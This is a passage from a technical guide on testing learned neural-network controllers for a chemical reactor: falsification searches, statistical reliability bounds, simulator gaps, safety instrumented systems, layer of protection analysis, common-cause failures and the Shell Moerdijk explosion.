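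| 2 | Meter 10% low, tank starts at 80 °C | Shut the coolant for 8 minutes, then cooled fully | 92 °C | +8 |
| 3 | Meter 15% low, tank starts at 84 °C | Shut the coolant and opened the feed for 7 minutes, then cooled fully | 102 °C | −2 |

Runs 1 and 2 would both pass a pass/fail test, but the scores show that the meter error in run 2 used up half the margin, so a larger error is worth trying.

Requirements with several parts need a rule for combining scores. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which "always" takes the lowest score over a period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. Taking the lower score causes trouble when the units differ. If the reactor has 12 °C and 0.5 bar to spare, the combined score is 0.5, and the search responds only to the pressure margin. Khandait, Arcaini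 and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe ForeSee, a tool that avoids comparing such scores directly. Engineers can also make the margins comparable by dividing each by its normal range.

A score can also lead the search away from a hazard. If the network overcools the tank for an hour and unreacted feed builds up, the temperature never rises above 80 °C and the run scores +20, better than run 1. The search will therefore avoid overcooling unless the engineers score the unreacted feed separately.

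### What the search changes

The engineers choose which quantities the search may change and by how much. On the reactor these might be the starting temperature, the coolant supply temperature, and the errors of several instruments. The computer simulates a run and scores it, and an optimizer uses the score to choose the next set of values. The search stops when a score falls below zero or the time runs out. If six quantities can each change once an hour, the optimizer must choose 144 numbers for a day-long run.

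Sensor errors matter for a learned controller because the network acts on its readings, not on the true state of the tank. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) presents a search that picks disturbances and measurement errors together. The search uses a known model of the plant but needs no knowledge of the controller's internals. The same algorithm found failures in both MPC and neural controllers.

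Other methods use more information to choose the next run. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, first find the critical time, when the run came closest to breaking the requirement. They then work backwards to calculate how a small change in each earlier input would have moved the plant at that moment, change all the inputs slightly in the worst direction and simulate again. The search can get stuck where every small change improves the score, so they restart it from random or otherwise chosen points. One of their test systems was a simulated steam condenser run by a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past readings. They report that their method always found failures in their case study where black-box searches, which use only inputs and scores, did not.

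Engineers need to choose carefully how far the search can vary each quantity. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), which trains controllers against an artificial opponent, notes that an unrestrained opponent can produce excessively large disturbances that dominate the training. Similarly, if a search on the reactor could make every thermometer read 50 °C low, it would find a failure at once, and the team would learn nothing about the network. But tight limits exclude some real faults, and the search can never vary something that the simulation does not contain. The engineers' choice of quantities is therefore itself a deviation list, and it may have gaps.

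### Random sampling and directed search

The simplest alternative to an optimizer is to choose every run at random. An annual competition for falsification tools, reported by Khandait and colleagues, includes random sampling as a baseline. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulated runs each. The table gives some results from 2026 for a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, where the search controls the throttle and the brake. Each entry gives the number of trials that found a failure, followed by the average number of runs those trials needed.

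| Requirement | Random sampling | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| After a shift into second gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (74) | 10 (9) | 10 (13) | 10 (14) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |

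ARIsTEO fits a quick approximate model to the simulation, searches that model for failures, and checks any it finds on the full simulation. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the inputs step by step, with a reward for each step that helps break the requirement. GLLMPro prompts a large language model with the requirement and the scores of earlier runs to generate new inputs.

Random sampling never broke the first requirement in 15,000 runs, because the car exceeds 120 only if the throttle stays open and the brake stays off nearly all the time. The language model broke it on the first run of every trial. Its prompts included the original signal names, such as throttle and brake, and an engineer who saw those names would have tried the same inputs. The benchmark has also been public for years, so it may have been in the model's training data. Neither advantage would help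 much against a network that fails at an odd combination of ordinary readings.

Random sampling sometimes outperforms optimization. On the last requirement, ARIsTEO found no violation in six of ten trials, while random sampling found one in every trial. Another benchmark tests a neural controller that positions a levitating magnet. When the tools could choose the form of their input signals, random sampling needed 39 runs on average and a Bayesian optimizer needed 367. When the organizers fixed the form, random sampling needed 277 and the optimizer 76. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner and advise engineers to choose a tool that suits the problem. A team testing a reactor controller would do well to run more than one tool.

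Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a reinforcement learning agent chooses a disturbance at each step and gets the highest reward for failures that come from probable disturbances. One early use was to find the most likely paths to a collision for a prototype system designed to prevent mid-air collisions.

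The probability greatly affects what the team learns. Suppose that a thermometer's error each minute follows a normal distribution, and that two sequences of nine readings both cause a trip. One has a single error of six standard deviations, and the other has nine errors of 1.5 standard deviations each. The relative likelihoods are e^(−18) and e^(−10.1), so the run of small errors is about 2,600 times as likely. An ordinary falsifier might report either. Adaptive stress testing would report the second, which is more useful for a HAZOP because it is more likely to occur in the plant. However, the method needs a probability for every disturbance, and engineers often have to guess these. It also gives the single most likely path, and a thousand less likely paths could together cause more failures.

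### From a failing run to a HAZOP entry

Before a HAZOP team can use a failing run, engineers first repeat it, because the failure may be a software error. Khandait and colleagues do this for the competition by passing the submitted inputs through an independent checker. The checker could not confirm some results from one tool, partly because that tool does not account for what happens between its sampling points.

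Next they simplify the run. An optimizer changes everything at once, so run 3 might also have had warm coolant, a noisy pressure signal and twenty other small departures from normal. The engineers set each condition back to normal in turn and leave it there if the run still fails. Suppose only the low feed reading and the warm start remain abnormal.

After finding a failure, testers find how far it extends. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a search for the boundary of the failing region. Where one test point passes and another fails, the search tests between them until a pass and a failure are at neighboring levels. For comparison, the researchers also ran the full grid of 1,152 trials. On the reactor, finding the smallest harmful meter error between 0% and 32% to the nearest 1% would take seven runs instead of 33. But this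 kind of search doesn't test between two points that both pass, so it can miss failures between them.

The engineers group failing runs that have the same wrong command and the same surviving conditions, so forty runs may become one entry. The stunt driving study links each failure mode to a physical cause, a measurement and an unsafe control action, which are roughly the columns a HAZOP needs. The engineers name the deviation using the guide words, as they would for any other cause. The row for run 3 might be as follows.

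| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less coolant flow with more feed flow | Network shuts coolant and opens feed when the feed meter reads at least 12% low and the tank is at 84 °C or above | Tank heats by 2 °C a minute and reaches the trip in 8 minutes; the alarm leaves operators 5 | Runtime monitor; SIS | Check feed meter against the heat balance; repeat all saved failing runs with the check in place |

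The heat balance check removes this cause, and the monitor covers other causes of the same command. Yaghoubi and Fainekos suggest retraining the network on the failing cases, but this may create new failures elsewhere, so the engineers would need to replay every saved failure and then search again.

The remedy often lies outside the controller. *RISK* (2026) reports an audit of the steam boiler at a commercial fertilizer plant. The boiler's conventional recovery procedure for an abnormal water level cut the firing and raised the water flow as specified, but the level still reached the emergency threshold and the protection system shut the boiler down. The plant then set earlier triggers for intervention, added a check that the valves respond, revised the controller tuning and scheduled regular calibration. A HAZOP team could record each of these changes as an action.

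### What a clean random test shows

Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 day-long runs, drawn at random from the conditions the plant will meet, and the controller fails in none of them. If the chance of a failure on any day is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the controller fails on fewer than 3 days in 10,000, or 0.11 days a year. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean runs. At a millisecond for each simulated minute, the 10,000 runs take four hours.

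This calculation requires independent runs, a scoring method that catches every failure, and an unchanged controller. Most importantly, conditions must occur as often in the runs as they do in the plant. Suppose that the controller fails on one in ten of the days when the feed meter is faulty, and that the simulator makes the meter faulty on one day in 5,000. The 10,000 runs then include about two faulty days, and there is an 82% chance that no run shows a failure. If the real meter is faulty on one day in 100, the controller will fail on one day in 1,000, more than three times the bound.

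Rare conditions deserve attention because learned controllers can do much worse in them. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) simulated networks that imitate an MPC controller for a nuclear reactor with changing power demand. When the demand was too steep for even the MPC controller to stay within its limits, the networks' violations were 20% to 44% larger than the MPC controller's. When such demands also lay outside the training conditions, the networks' violations were 10 to 24 times as large. A safety layer around the networks reduced the violations to the MPC controller's level in both cases.

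In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can show little about very reliable software. Suppose the target is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program meets it takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli also argued that using several separately written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together.

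Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean test. If the tester had no strong opinion beforehand, a program that has run for time t without failure has a probability of about

t / (t + s)

of lasting a further time s. After 10,000 clean days, the reactor's controller has a 96.5% chance of getting through the next year and an even chance of getting through the next 27. To claim much more, the tester has to start with a strong belief that the program is good, and the claim then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and colleagues later advised the nuclear industry that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest" and that safety cases should not require more.

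A process controller usually has an easier reliability target than an aircraft, and simulation is much faster than real time. To show that the reactor's controller fails less than once in 10,000 years, the engineers need about 11 million simulated days without a failure. At the same speed, these would take one processor six months, or a hundred processors two days. For a plant this simple, whether the simulated days are like real ones therefore matters more than the length of the test.

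### Why a directed search gives no failure rate

The rule of thumb does not apply to a directed search. An optimizer chooses each run based on earlier results, so the share of its runs that fail has no fixed relation to how often the plant will fail. CRLFal broke the car's speed requirement in about 31 runs, but 15,000 random runs without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2 in 10,000 random inputs break it. Reading the search result as a failure rate of one in 31 would overestimate that share by a factor of at least 160.

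A directed search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret. The competition includes the neural steam condenser from Yaghoubi and Fainekos's paper. Its pressure has to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run, while the steam flow varies by up to ±0.25%. In the 2026 competition, no tool that tried the condenser found a failure. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) had already recorded that FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026, found a failure on the same benchmark in all ten trials, after 45 runs on average. FReaK fits a linear model to the simulation and calculates that model's worst run. Five other tools found no failures that year. Anyone who saw only the 2026 results might think the controller was safe, although the searches had missed its failures.

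One tool, Part-X, tries to estimate a failure rate. It divides the input space into regions, estimates the score in each with a statistical model, and gives limits on the share of inputs that fail. For the condenser, with freely chosen signals, both limits were zero. Both were also zero for the second-gear requirement, with the organizers' fixed signals, although Part-X itself found a failure in every trial. Random sampling needed 74 runs on average to break that requirement, which suggests more than 1% of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyze these limits in depth. A team should not use them as evidence of safety without checking them against random runs.

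Engineers can get a valid failure rate from a biased test if they know exactly how biased it is. For example, they could make feed meter faults 100 times as common in the simulator as in the plant and count each failure on a faulty day as one hundredth of a failure. More of the runs then cover conditions where failures are likely. This method requires a known probability for every run, which an optimizer that follows scores does not provide.

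*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. The reactor's team needs both. A directed search is better for finding entries for the deviation list, and the team can use the random runs to estimate how often the controller will fail in ways that are not on it.

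### Estimating the kinds of failure not yet seen

Random runs can also indicate how complete the list is. Suppose that 10,000 runs of the reactor produce several kinds of failure, and that seven of these kinds appear in exactly one run each. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I.J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next run shows a new kind at

(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs) = 7 / 10,000 = 0.0007.

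If each run shows at most one kind of failure, a run picked at random from the 10,000 has a 7 in 10,000 chance of showing a kind that no other run shows, because seven kinds appeared only once. The next run is drawn in the same way, so its chance of showing a new kind is about the same. For the reactor, a chance of 0.0007 a day means a new kind of failure roughly every four years. This figure is uncertain, since the count of 7 could easily have been 3 or 14.

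Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how much of an animal population a survey has missed. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, particularly fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. Böhme treats each kind of program behavior, such as a path through the code, as a species. If testing has found no bug so far, and any bug would appear as new behavior, the chance that the next input produces new behavior is an upper estimate of the chance that it reveals a bug.

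This is the closest thing to a measure of cause-completeness for a HAZOP. It estimates how often the missing causes will occur, so it does not need the unknown total that held back Taylor and colleagues. It cannot show how many causes are missing or which of them would be serious. A chance of 0.0007 could come from one undiscovered kind of cause or from 700 kinds that each occur on one day in a million.

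The estimate requires random, independent runs, so failures from a directed search do not count, and the team must start again if it retrains the network. The team also has to decide how to group failures into kinds before it sees the results. If it treated each failing run as a separate kind, 50 failures would give an estimate of 0.005. If it called them all "controller fault", the estimate would be zero. Even with a sensible grouping, an estimate of zero does not rule out other kinds of failure, because a kind that occurs on one day in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 runs.

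### Adding up the cells

Dong and colleagues combine random testing with evidence about small regions of the input space. They developed their method for classifiers, such as the camera systems of underwater vehicles, to estimate the probability that a random input in real use will be misclassified. In outline, engineers divide the inputs into small cells and estimate, for each cell, the probability that an input in use falls in it and the share of inputs there that the network gets wrong. Multiplying these two numbers for each cell and adding the results gives the overall probability of error.

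For the reactor, an error would be a hazardous command. Three large cells are enough to show how the sum behaves.

| Cell | Share of decisions | Hazardous commands within the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 90% | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000009 |
| Feed rate changing | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000099 |
| Instrument fault | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |

The total is about 1.1 hazardous commands in 100,000 decisions, and 90% of it comes from the cell where the plant spends 0.1% of its time. If instrument faults are twice as common as the engineers think, the total nearly doubles. A twofold error in the first row would hardly change it.

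This estimate separates how the plant is used from how the network behaves, which a bound from clean runs alone does not. If operators start to change the feed rate more often, the engineers can update one column without testing the network again. They can also run most of the tests in the cells that contribute most. Dong and colleagues measure the share of bad inputs in a cell because they think a yes-or-no answer on whether any exist is rarely achievable and doesn't show how bad the network is.

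The method is harder to apply to process control. In a classifier, all the images in a small enough cell should have the same label, so wrong answers are easy to identify. But a valve command may be harmless once and hazardous if the network repeats it for ten minutes, so a cell would have to include some history. Even without it, twelve readings give far too many cells to sample each one. The engineers would have to test only a sample of the cells, so they could again miss a rare but hazardous one.

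Dong and colleagues make the estimate part of a larger safety argument. The argument starts with an extended HAZOP to identify hazards, then uses fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine, to work out how reliable each learned part has to be. The testing targets therefore depend on the deviation list, so the tests have no target for a hazard missing from the list.

### The simulator and the plant

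Every result in this section describes the simulated plant. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of language models that help to run a simulated chemical process, includes 178 automated tests of its simulator. Some check, for example, that no material disappears during a leak, and one shows that cutting the calculation step to a quarter changes the temperatures by only about 0.001 °C. According to the paper, the tests support the simulator's numerical consistency but do not establish that it matches an industrial plant. The simulated reactor also uses simplified chemistry in which the reactions cannot run backwards.

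A simulator may produce failures that the real plant would never have, which wastes the team's time and perhaps leads them to add an unnecessary safeguard. It may also leave out conditions in which the real plant would fail. *Taming the Adversary* lists wind, payload shifts, biased actuators and unmodeled dynamics among the things that simulations of physical systems rarely reproduce, and warns that a controller that did well in simulation can become unstable in use. For a chemical plant, the list would include fouling, leaks, sticking valves and impurities in the feed.

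A small gap can outweigh all the testing. Suppose that on 1% of days the plant is in some condition that the simulator does not contain. The 10,000 clean runs provide no evidence about those days, so in the worst case the controller fails on every one of them. The bound on its failure rate is then

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103 a day,

or 3.8 times a year instead of 0.11. A billion clean runs would lower it only to 0.01 a day. The engineers gain far more by making the simulator cover half of the missing days.

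Engineers can reduce the gap between the simulator and the plant by varying what they are unsure of. If each run draws the reaction rate, the heat released and the valve response at random from their plausible ranges, finding no failures is evidence about that whole range of plants. The runs still omit whatever nobody thought to vary, such as the unexpected reaction at Moerdijk.

Plant data can reveal some of what is missing. Before the learned controller takes over, engineers can feed it live readings while the old controller runs the plant, and record the commands it would have sent. These readings include real noise, drift and faults. Three years without a hazardous command would bound the rate of such commands at about one a year, without a simulator. But the old controller keeps the plant in its usual conditions, so the test would not show what happens after the network has overcooled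 the tank for an hour.

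## Relying on an independent safety instrumented system

The SIS on the invented reactor trips at 100 °C whatever caused the heating. Like a runtime monitor, it works without a list of triggering conditions. It also needs no simulator that reproduces those conditions. The interlocks that Fadhili kept, according to Engineer Live, are this kind of protection.

An independent safety instrumented system makes the lack of a complete deviation list harmless only if it has a trip for every serious hazard and each trip acts in time. Demands on the trips must be rare, and nothing that upsets the network may also disable them.

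### The time a trip has

Process safety time is the time a plant takes to get from a fault to the accident if no safeguard acts. In the worst joint fault, the reactor heats by 2 °C a minute and reaches 120 °C after 20 minutes. The SIS trips at 100 °C, 10 minutes before that. Full cooling has to start below 116 °C, so the thermometer, the logic and the valves have 8 minutes to respond.

If the thermometer sits in a metal pocket and lags the tank by a minute, the tank is already at 102 °C when the reading reaches 100 °C. The logic takes a second or two and the valves take 30 seconds, during which the tank warms by another degree. After the usual further rise of 4 °C, the temperature peaks at 107 °C. The response takes a minute and a half of the 8 minutes, and a common rule of thumb allows half of that time. With the 30% model error considered earlier, the same calculation gives a peak of about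 112 °C.

Even if every part of the SIS worked as specified, the trip would still not protect a tank in which reactant had built up during an hour of overcooling. It protects against a temperature rise from any cause, but only if the tank's contents are roughly what the engineers assumed when they set the trip at 100 °C.

### Integrity levels and the arithmetic of layers

Engineers group safety systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to the probability that the system fails on a demand.

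| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For a simple system, the probability that the trip fails on demand depends on how often it develops hidden dangerous faults and how often it is tested. Suppose such a fault, for example a stuck relay, occurs once in 50 years on average, and technicians test the trip once a year. A fault occurs on average halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for about six months. The trip is therefore out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time, which is also its chance of failing on demand. Testing twice a year would halve that chance.

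Brazendale warned in 1995 of "a great danger in 'the numbers game'", because design errors and shared causes of failure limit what a system achieves, whatever its calculated reliability. The draft standard he described set 0.00001 as the lowest failure probability that could be claimed for any single system. For safety integrity levels 3 and 4, it required both a calculation from component data and a record of the components' use in many systems, including some in a similar environment.

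In layer of protection analysis, a team multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating fault by the probability that each independent layer fails to stop it. The team then compares the result with the accident rate the company will tolerate. The table shows this calculation for the reactor, assuming that operators with enough time fail to respond to one alarm in ten. The relief device gets no credit because it is assumed to be too small to handle a runaway reaction.

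| Initiating fault | Faults a year | Operators fail | Trip fails | Runaways a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional loop shuts coolant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Network shuts coolant and opens feed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The same network fault, once a year | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The joint fault gives the operators too little time between the alarm and the trip, so the team has to assume that they always fail to respond. That alone makes a runaway ten times as likely as with the conventional loop. If the network also makes the error once a year instead of once in ten years, the rate rises tenfold again, to one runaway in 100 years.

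Suppose the company tolerates one runaway in 10,000 years, a target the conventional loop meets. If the network causes one demand in ten years, its trip can fail at most once in 1,000 demands, but at one demand a year the limit is once in 10,000. The assumed demand rate therefore determines how reliable the SIS must be, and each step up has drawbacks. Brazendale reproduced part of a table from the draft standard for systems with two channels, either of which can trip the plant. Without automatic self-checks, technicians had to test such a system every six months for level 1 and every two months for level 2. It would also trip the plant needlessly about every 1.4 years, compared with about every 1.6 to 1.9 years for the single-channel systems listed for level 1.

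### The demand rate of a new controller

One fault in ten years is a limit on what engineers may claim. According to Brazendale, the draft allowed a lower demand rate for a control system only if the system itself had gone through the standard's full process. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a page on an engineers' forum, gives the limit as 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 11 years.

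The limit alone doesn't justify using that figure for a controller. The draft also required engineers to support a control system's failure rate with analysis or operating experience. For PID loops, they can use the records of many similar loops. A newly trained network has no such record, so a team that enters 0.1 in its worksheet out of habit is assuming a failure rate it still needs to support.

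Showing a demand rate below 0.1 a year with 95% confidence takes about 30 years without a demand, by the rule of three from the discussion of random testing. One year without a demand shows only that the rate is probably below 3 a year. With a trip that fails once in 100 demands, that allows up to 0.03 runaways a year, or one every 33 years. Thirty identical reactors could provide the evidence in a single year, but they would all have to run the same network, and companies usually train a controller for a particular plant.

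A failed trip may show up only in an accident, but a demand is recorded even when the trip works, so the team can check its assumed demand rate against the plant's log. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be about 0.5%, so two demands would be good grounds for reopening the analysis. A year without demands is much weaker evidence that the assumed rate is right, since a controller that causes one demand a year on average has a 37% chance of causing none in its first year. Handovers to the fallback controller and corrections by a runtime monitor happen more often than demands and can give an earlier warning.

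The multiplication of demand rate by failure probability also assumes that demands are rare compared with tests. If they are frequent, a demand will usually arrive soon after a hidden fault develops, before technicians can find it. For a trip with fault rate λ and a test every T years, the accident rate at D demands a year is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)],

where the bracket is the chance that a demand arrives between the fault and the next test. With λ = 0.02 and T = 1, the results are as follows.

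| Demands a year | Simple product | Allowing for the test interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

The simple product is nearly exact for rare demands and too pessimistic for frequent ones. At one demand a month, it predicts a runaway every 8 years, while the better formula predicts one every 55 years. At any demand rate, the reactor cannot run away more often than the trip fails, which is once in 50 years. This limit is not reassuring, because when demands are this frequent the SIS has become part of the ordinary control system and almost every hidden fault ends in an accident. The standards treat this as a separate mode of operation and rate such systems by dangerous failures per unit of time.

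A cautious team would assume one demand a year for a new network until the log shows otherwise, and add protection to make up the difference. A runtime monitor is the obvious candidate, but the team can claim only limited credit for it if it runs in the plant's control system. Kenexis, a consultancy, explains that IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, caps the risk reduction from the control system at a factor of 10 and lets a team count that system at most twice in one scenario. If the network causes the fault and a monitor in the same system blocks it, the team has counted the system twice and can claim no credit for an alarm from it. For one demand a year, the monitor would then reduce the runaway rate from 0.01 to 0.001 a year, however thorough the proof behind it.

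### Hazards that have no trip

Engineers build a trip only for a hazard that someone has identified. Under the draft Brazendale described, analysts had to specify each hazardous event's consequences, likelihood, sequence of events and required level of safety. Engineers then wrote down the process conditions at which the SIS had to act. If the HAZOP misses a hazard, nobody specifies those conditions, so the SIS has no trip for it.

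Even an identified hazard, such as unreacted feed, may have no measurement that the SIS can trip on. The SIS could trip on an estimate instead, as a monitor might, but it would then depend on several more instruments and a model of the reaction. Slow damage, such as cracks from repeated temperature swings, never reaches a trip point.

Limits on individual variables can also miss steps taken in the wrong order. Suppose the network opens the feed during start-up while the tank is still at 50 °C. The feed rate and the temperature are each normal at some stage of start-up, so a limit on either one would not detect the error, and the feed would accumulate because the reaction is slow in a cold tank. An interlock that keeps the feed valve shut below 70 °C would prevent this, but a team would specify one only if it had thought of this sequence.

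A few missing trips can outweigh the quality of the others. Suppose the network sends a hazardous command once in ten years, and 95% of these commands lead to a hazard that has a trip. The accident rate is

0.1 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.006 a year,

about six times the figure with full coverage. Some 84% of these accidents come from the 5% of commands that no trip covers. If the company replaced its SIS with one ten times as reliable, the rate would fall by only 14%, to 0.0051. Finding and covering half of the missing hazards would cut it by more than 40%.

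Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, reported the HSE's analysis of incidents with computer-controlled plant in about 1991. Poor safety integrity, typically a lack of back-up safety devices, accounted for more than 30% of the causes, and poor specification, typically through unrecognised hazards, for more than 10%. The HSE's records are not a random sample of plants, and they concern the first generation of industrial computers. Jones was already uneasy about the "neural computers" that suppliers were promising.

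Installing a learned controller can widen this gap even if every trip stays in place, because engineers chose the trips for the old controller's faults. If the PID loops held the tank near 80 °C for 20 years, engineers had little reason to study an hour of overcooling, and the old HAZOP may not mention it. The network might overcool the tank in its first month because its penalty weights deviations above 80 °C more heavily than deviations below it. The team therefore has to review the deviations again for the new controller, including those the old loops made implausible.

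### Shared sensors, shared valves and bypasses

The multiplication in layer of protection analysis is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the SIS and the controller share a thermometer that fails to a low reading once in 50 years. The controller then closes the coolant valve, and the trip never receives a reading of 100 °C. Every such fault ends in a runaway, so this cause alone contributes 0.02 runaways a year, 20 times the 0.001 that the team calculated for the network's joint fault.

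A PID loop with a shared thermometer has the same flaw. But each PID loop uses one measurement, so a faulty pressure reading disturbs only the loop that controls pressure. The network uses all twelve readings to set all four valves. If the SIS has a pressure trip that shares its sensor with the network, a falsely low reading could lead the network to open the feed and close the vent while also preventing the trip from activating. Any sensor shared with the SIS could therefore cause any wrong command, which is a good reason to give the SIS its own sensors.

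Sharing a valve can also compromise the trip's independence. If the trip has to open the coolant valve that the network has just closed, and the valve sticks, the same valve causes both the demand on the trip and its failure. Engineers usually want a separate shut-off valve on the feed. They also need to check that the computer running the network cannot hold a shared valve in place against the trip.

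Adding a second sensor helps less when some faults affect both sensors. With the figures used above, one thermometer fails on 0.01 of demands. If either of two thermometers can trip the plant and their faults are independent, both would be faulty on about 0.00013 of demands, an improvement of 75 times. If 5% of faults affect both at once, say because a technician calibrated both with the same faulty instrument, both would be faulty on about 0.0006 of demands, an improvement of only 16 times. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults, so a third identical thermometer would reduce it very little.

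Brazendale listed the conditions under which the draft let engineers combine the integrity levels of two parallel protection systems. The systems had to work in different ways, which generally meant measuring a different variable and moving a different valve. They had to use different technologies, be physically separate, share no parts or services whose failure could disable both, and have separate operating, maintenance and test procedures. Any shared support system had to fail mostly in the safe direction. On the reactor, a temperature trip that opens the coolant valve and a relay-based pressure trip that closes a separate feed valve would come close to meeting these conditions, unlike two copies of the temperature trip in one cabinet.

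A trip provides no independent protection while it is bypassed. Technicians switch a trip off to test it, and operators may switch it off during start-up, when readings are abnormal. If the trip is off for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, its probability of failure roughly doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. If those hours fall in start-ups, when the network is ten times as likely to cause a demand, about 9% of all demands arrive with the trip off. The probability of failure is then about 0.1, and a trip designed for the boundary between levels 1 and 2 performs at the bottom of level 1. The plant can avoid this by running on the conventional controller whenever a trip is off.

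Leveson writes that the expert HAZOP at the fertilizer plant did not adequately consider, among other things, "common causes that defeat assumptions about redundancy and independence." A team working through the plant line by line may find each of these faults separately and still not notice that the same sensor appears in both the cause and safeguard columns.

### When a trip does harm: Shell Moerdijk

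The explosion at Shell Moerdijk on 3 June 2014, discussed earlier for the mistaken belief about its catalyst, also involved a trip that worked as designed. The plant made styrene monomer and propylene oxide, and operators were restarting it after a routine catalyst change, warming the reactors by circulating ethylbenzene. The control board operator thought the warming was too slow and raised the rate by hand. The ethylbenzene began to react on the fresh catalyst, giving off heat and gas.

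Flows and levels were swinging widely, and alarms sounded regularly, as they had in earlier restarts. The liquid in a downstream separation vessel rose above its limit, and an automatic trip closed the line that carried gas from the vessel to the flare, where the plant burned off unwanted gas. The trip was sensibly meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but with the line shut, gas from the runaway reaction could not escape. Two explosions followed, injuring two people.

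Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, a one-page entry in a database of incident lessons, lists the trip among the critical factors. The level later returned to normal, but the operator did not reset the trip, so the line stayed shut. Leveson adds that the control system had no automatic reset. Engineers had configured the system for normal running, so it gave the operators little help during a restart and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure rose. The reactors also had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. Marsh's root causes include a relief system too small for the unexpected reaction, a new catalyst formulation used without repeating the 1977 tests of the original, and the company's inadequate investigation of a similar incident at a sister plant.

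Every protective device worked as designed until the reactor burst. Multiplying failure probabilities would not have revealed the problem, because no component failed on demand. The designers had mistakenly chosen an action that was safe when the liquid level was high but dangerous during a runaway reaction, which they had considered impossible.

A HAZOP team can look for such errors by applying guide words to each trip, as it does to the handover. For the reactor, "part of" is the most revealing guide word. If the trip opens the coolant valve fully but the feed valve sticks open, the temperature falls and the operators may conclude that the trip has worked. Meanwhile, unreacted feed builds up in the cold tank, the same hazard that the network creates by overcooling. A second shut-off valve on the feed, with a switch that confirms it has closed, would guard against this.

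The guide word "other than" suggests looking at what happens after the trip. If the operators reset it at 95 °C and the network resumes control, the network may compute the same command from similar readings and cause a second demand within minutes. The team can require the fallback controller to take over after every trip, and can keep the network out of service until an engineer has found out what caused the trip. The record of each trip is also one of the few direct observations of a triggering condition that the plant will produce.

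### Standards and official guidance

IEC 61511 builds on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the February bundle of IEC 61511, contains the 2016 edition of part 1 with a 2017 amendment. IEC issued another bundle in June, so engineers should check which edition of part 1 they have before citing a clause. In the 2016 edition, clause 9.3 covers the control system as a protection layer, and clause 9.4 covers preventing common cause failures. Both clauses apply to control systems in general, so a neural network running in a DCS is subject to the same limit on credited risk reduction and the same separation rules as a PID loop.

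The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists part 7 as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. The changes IEC mentions include a clearer scope for artificial intelligence in part 1 and new requirements on common cause failures in part 2.

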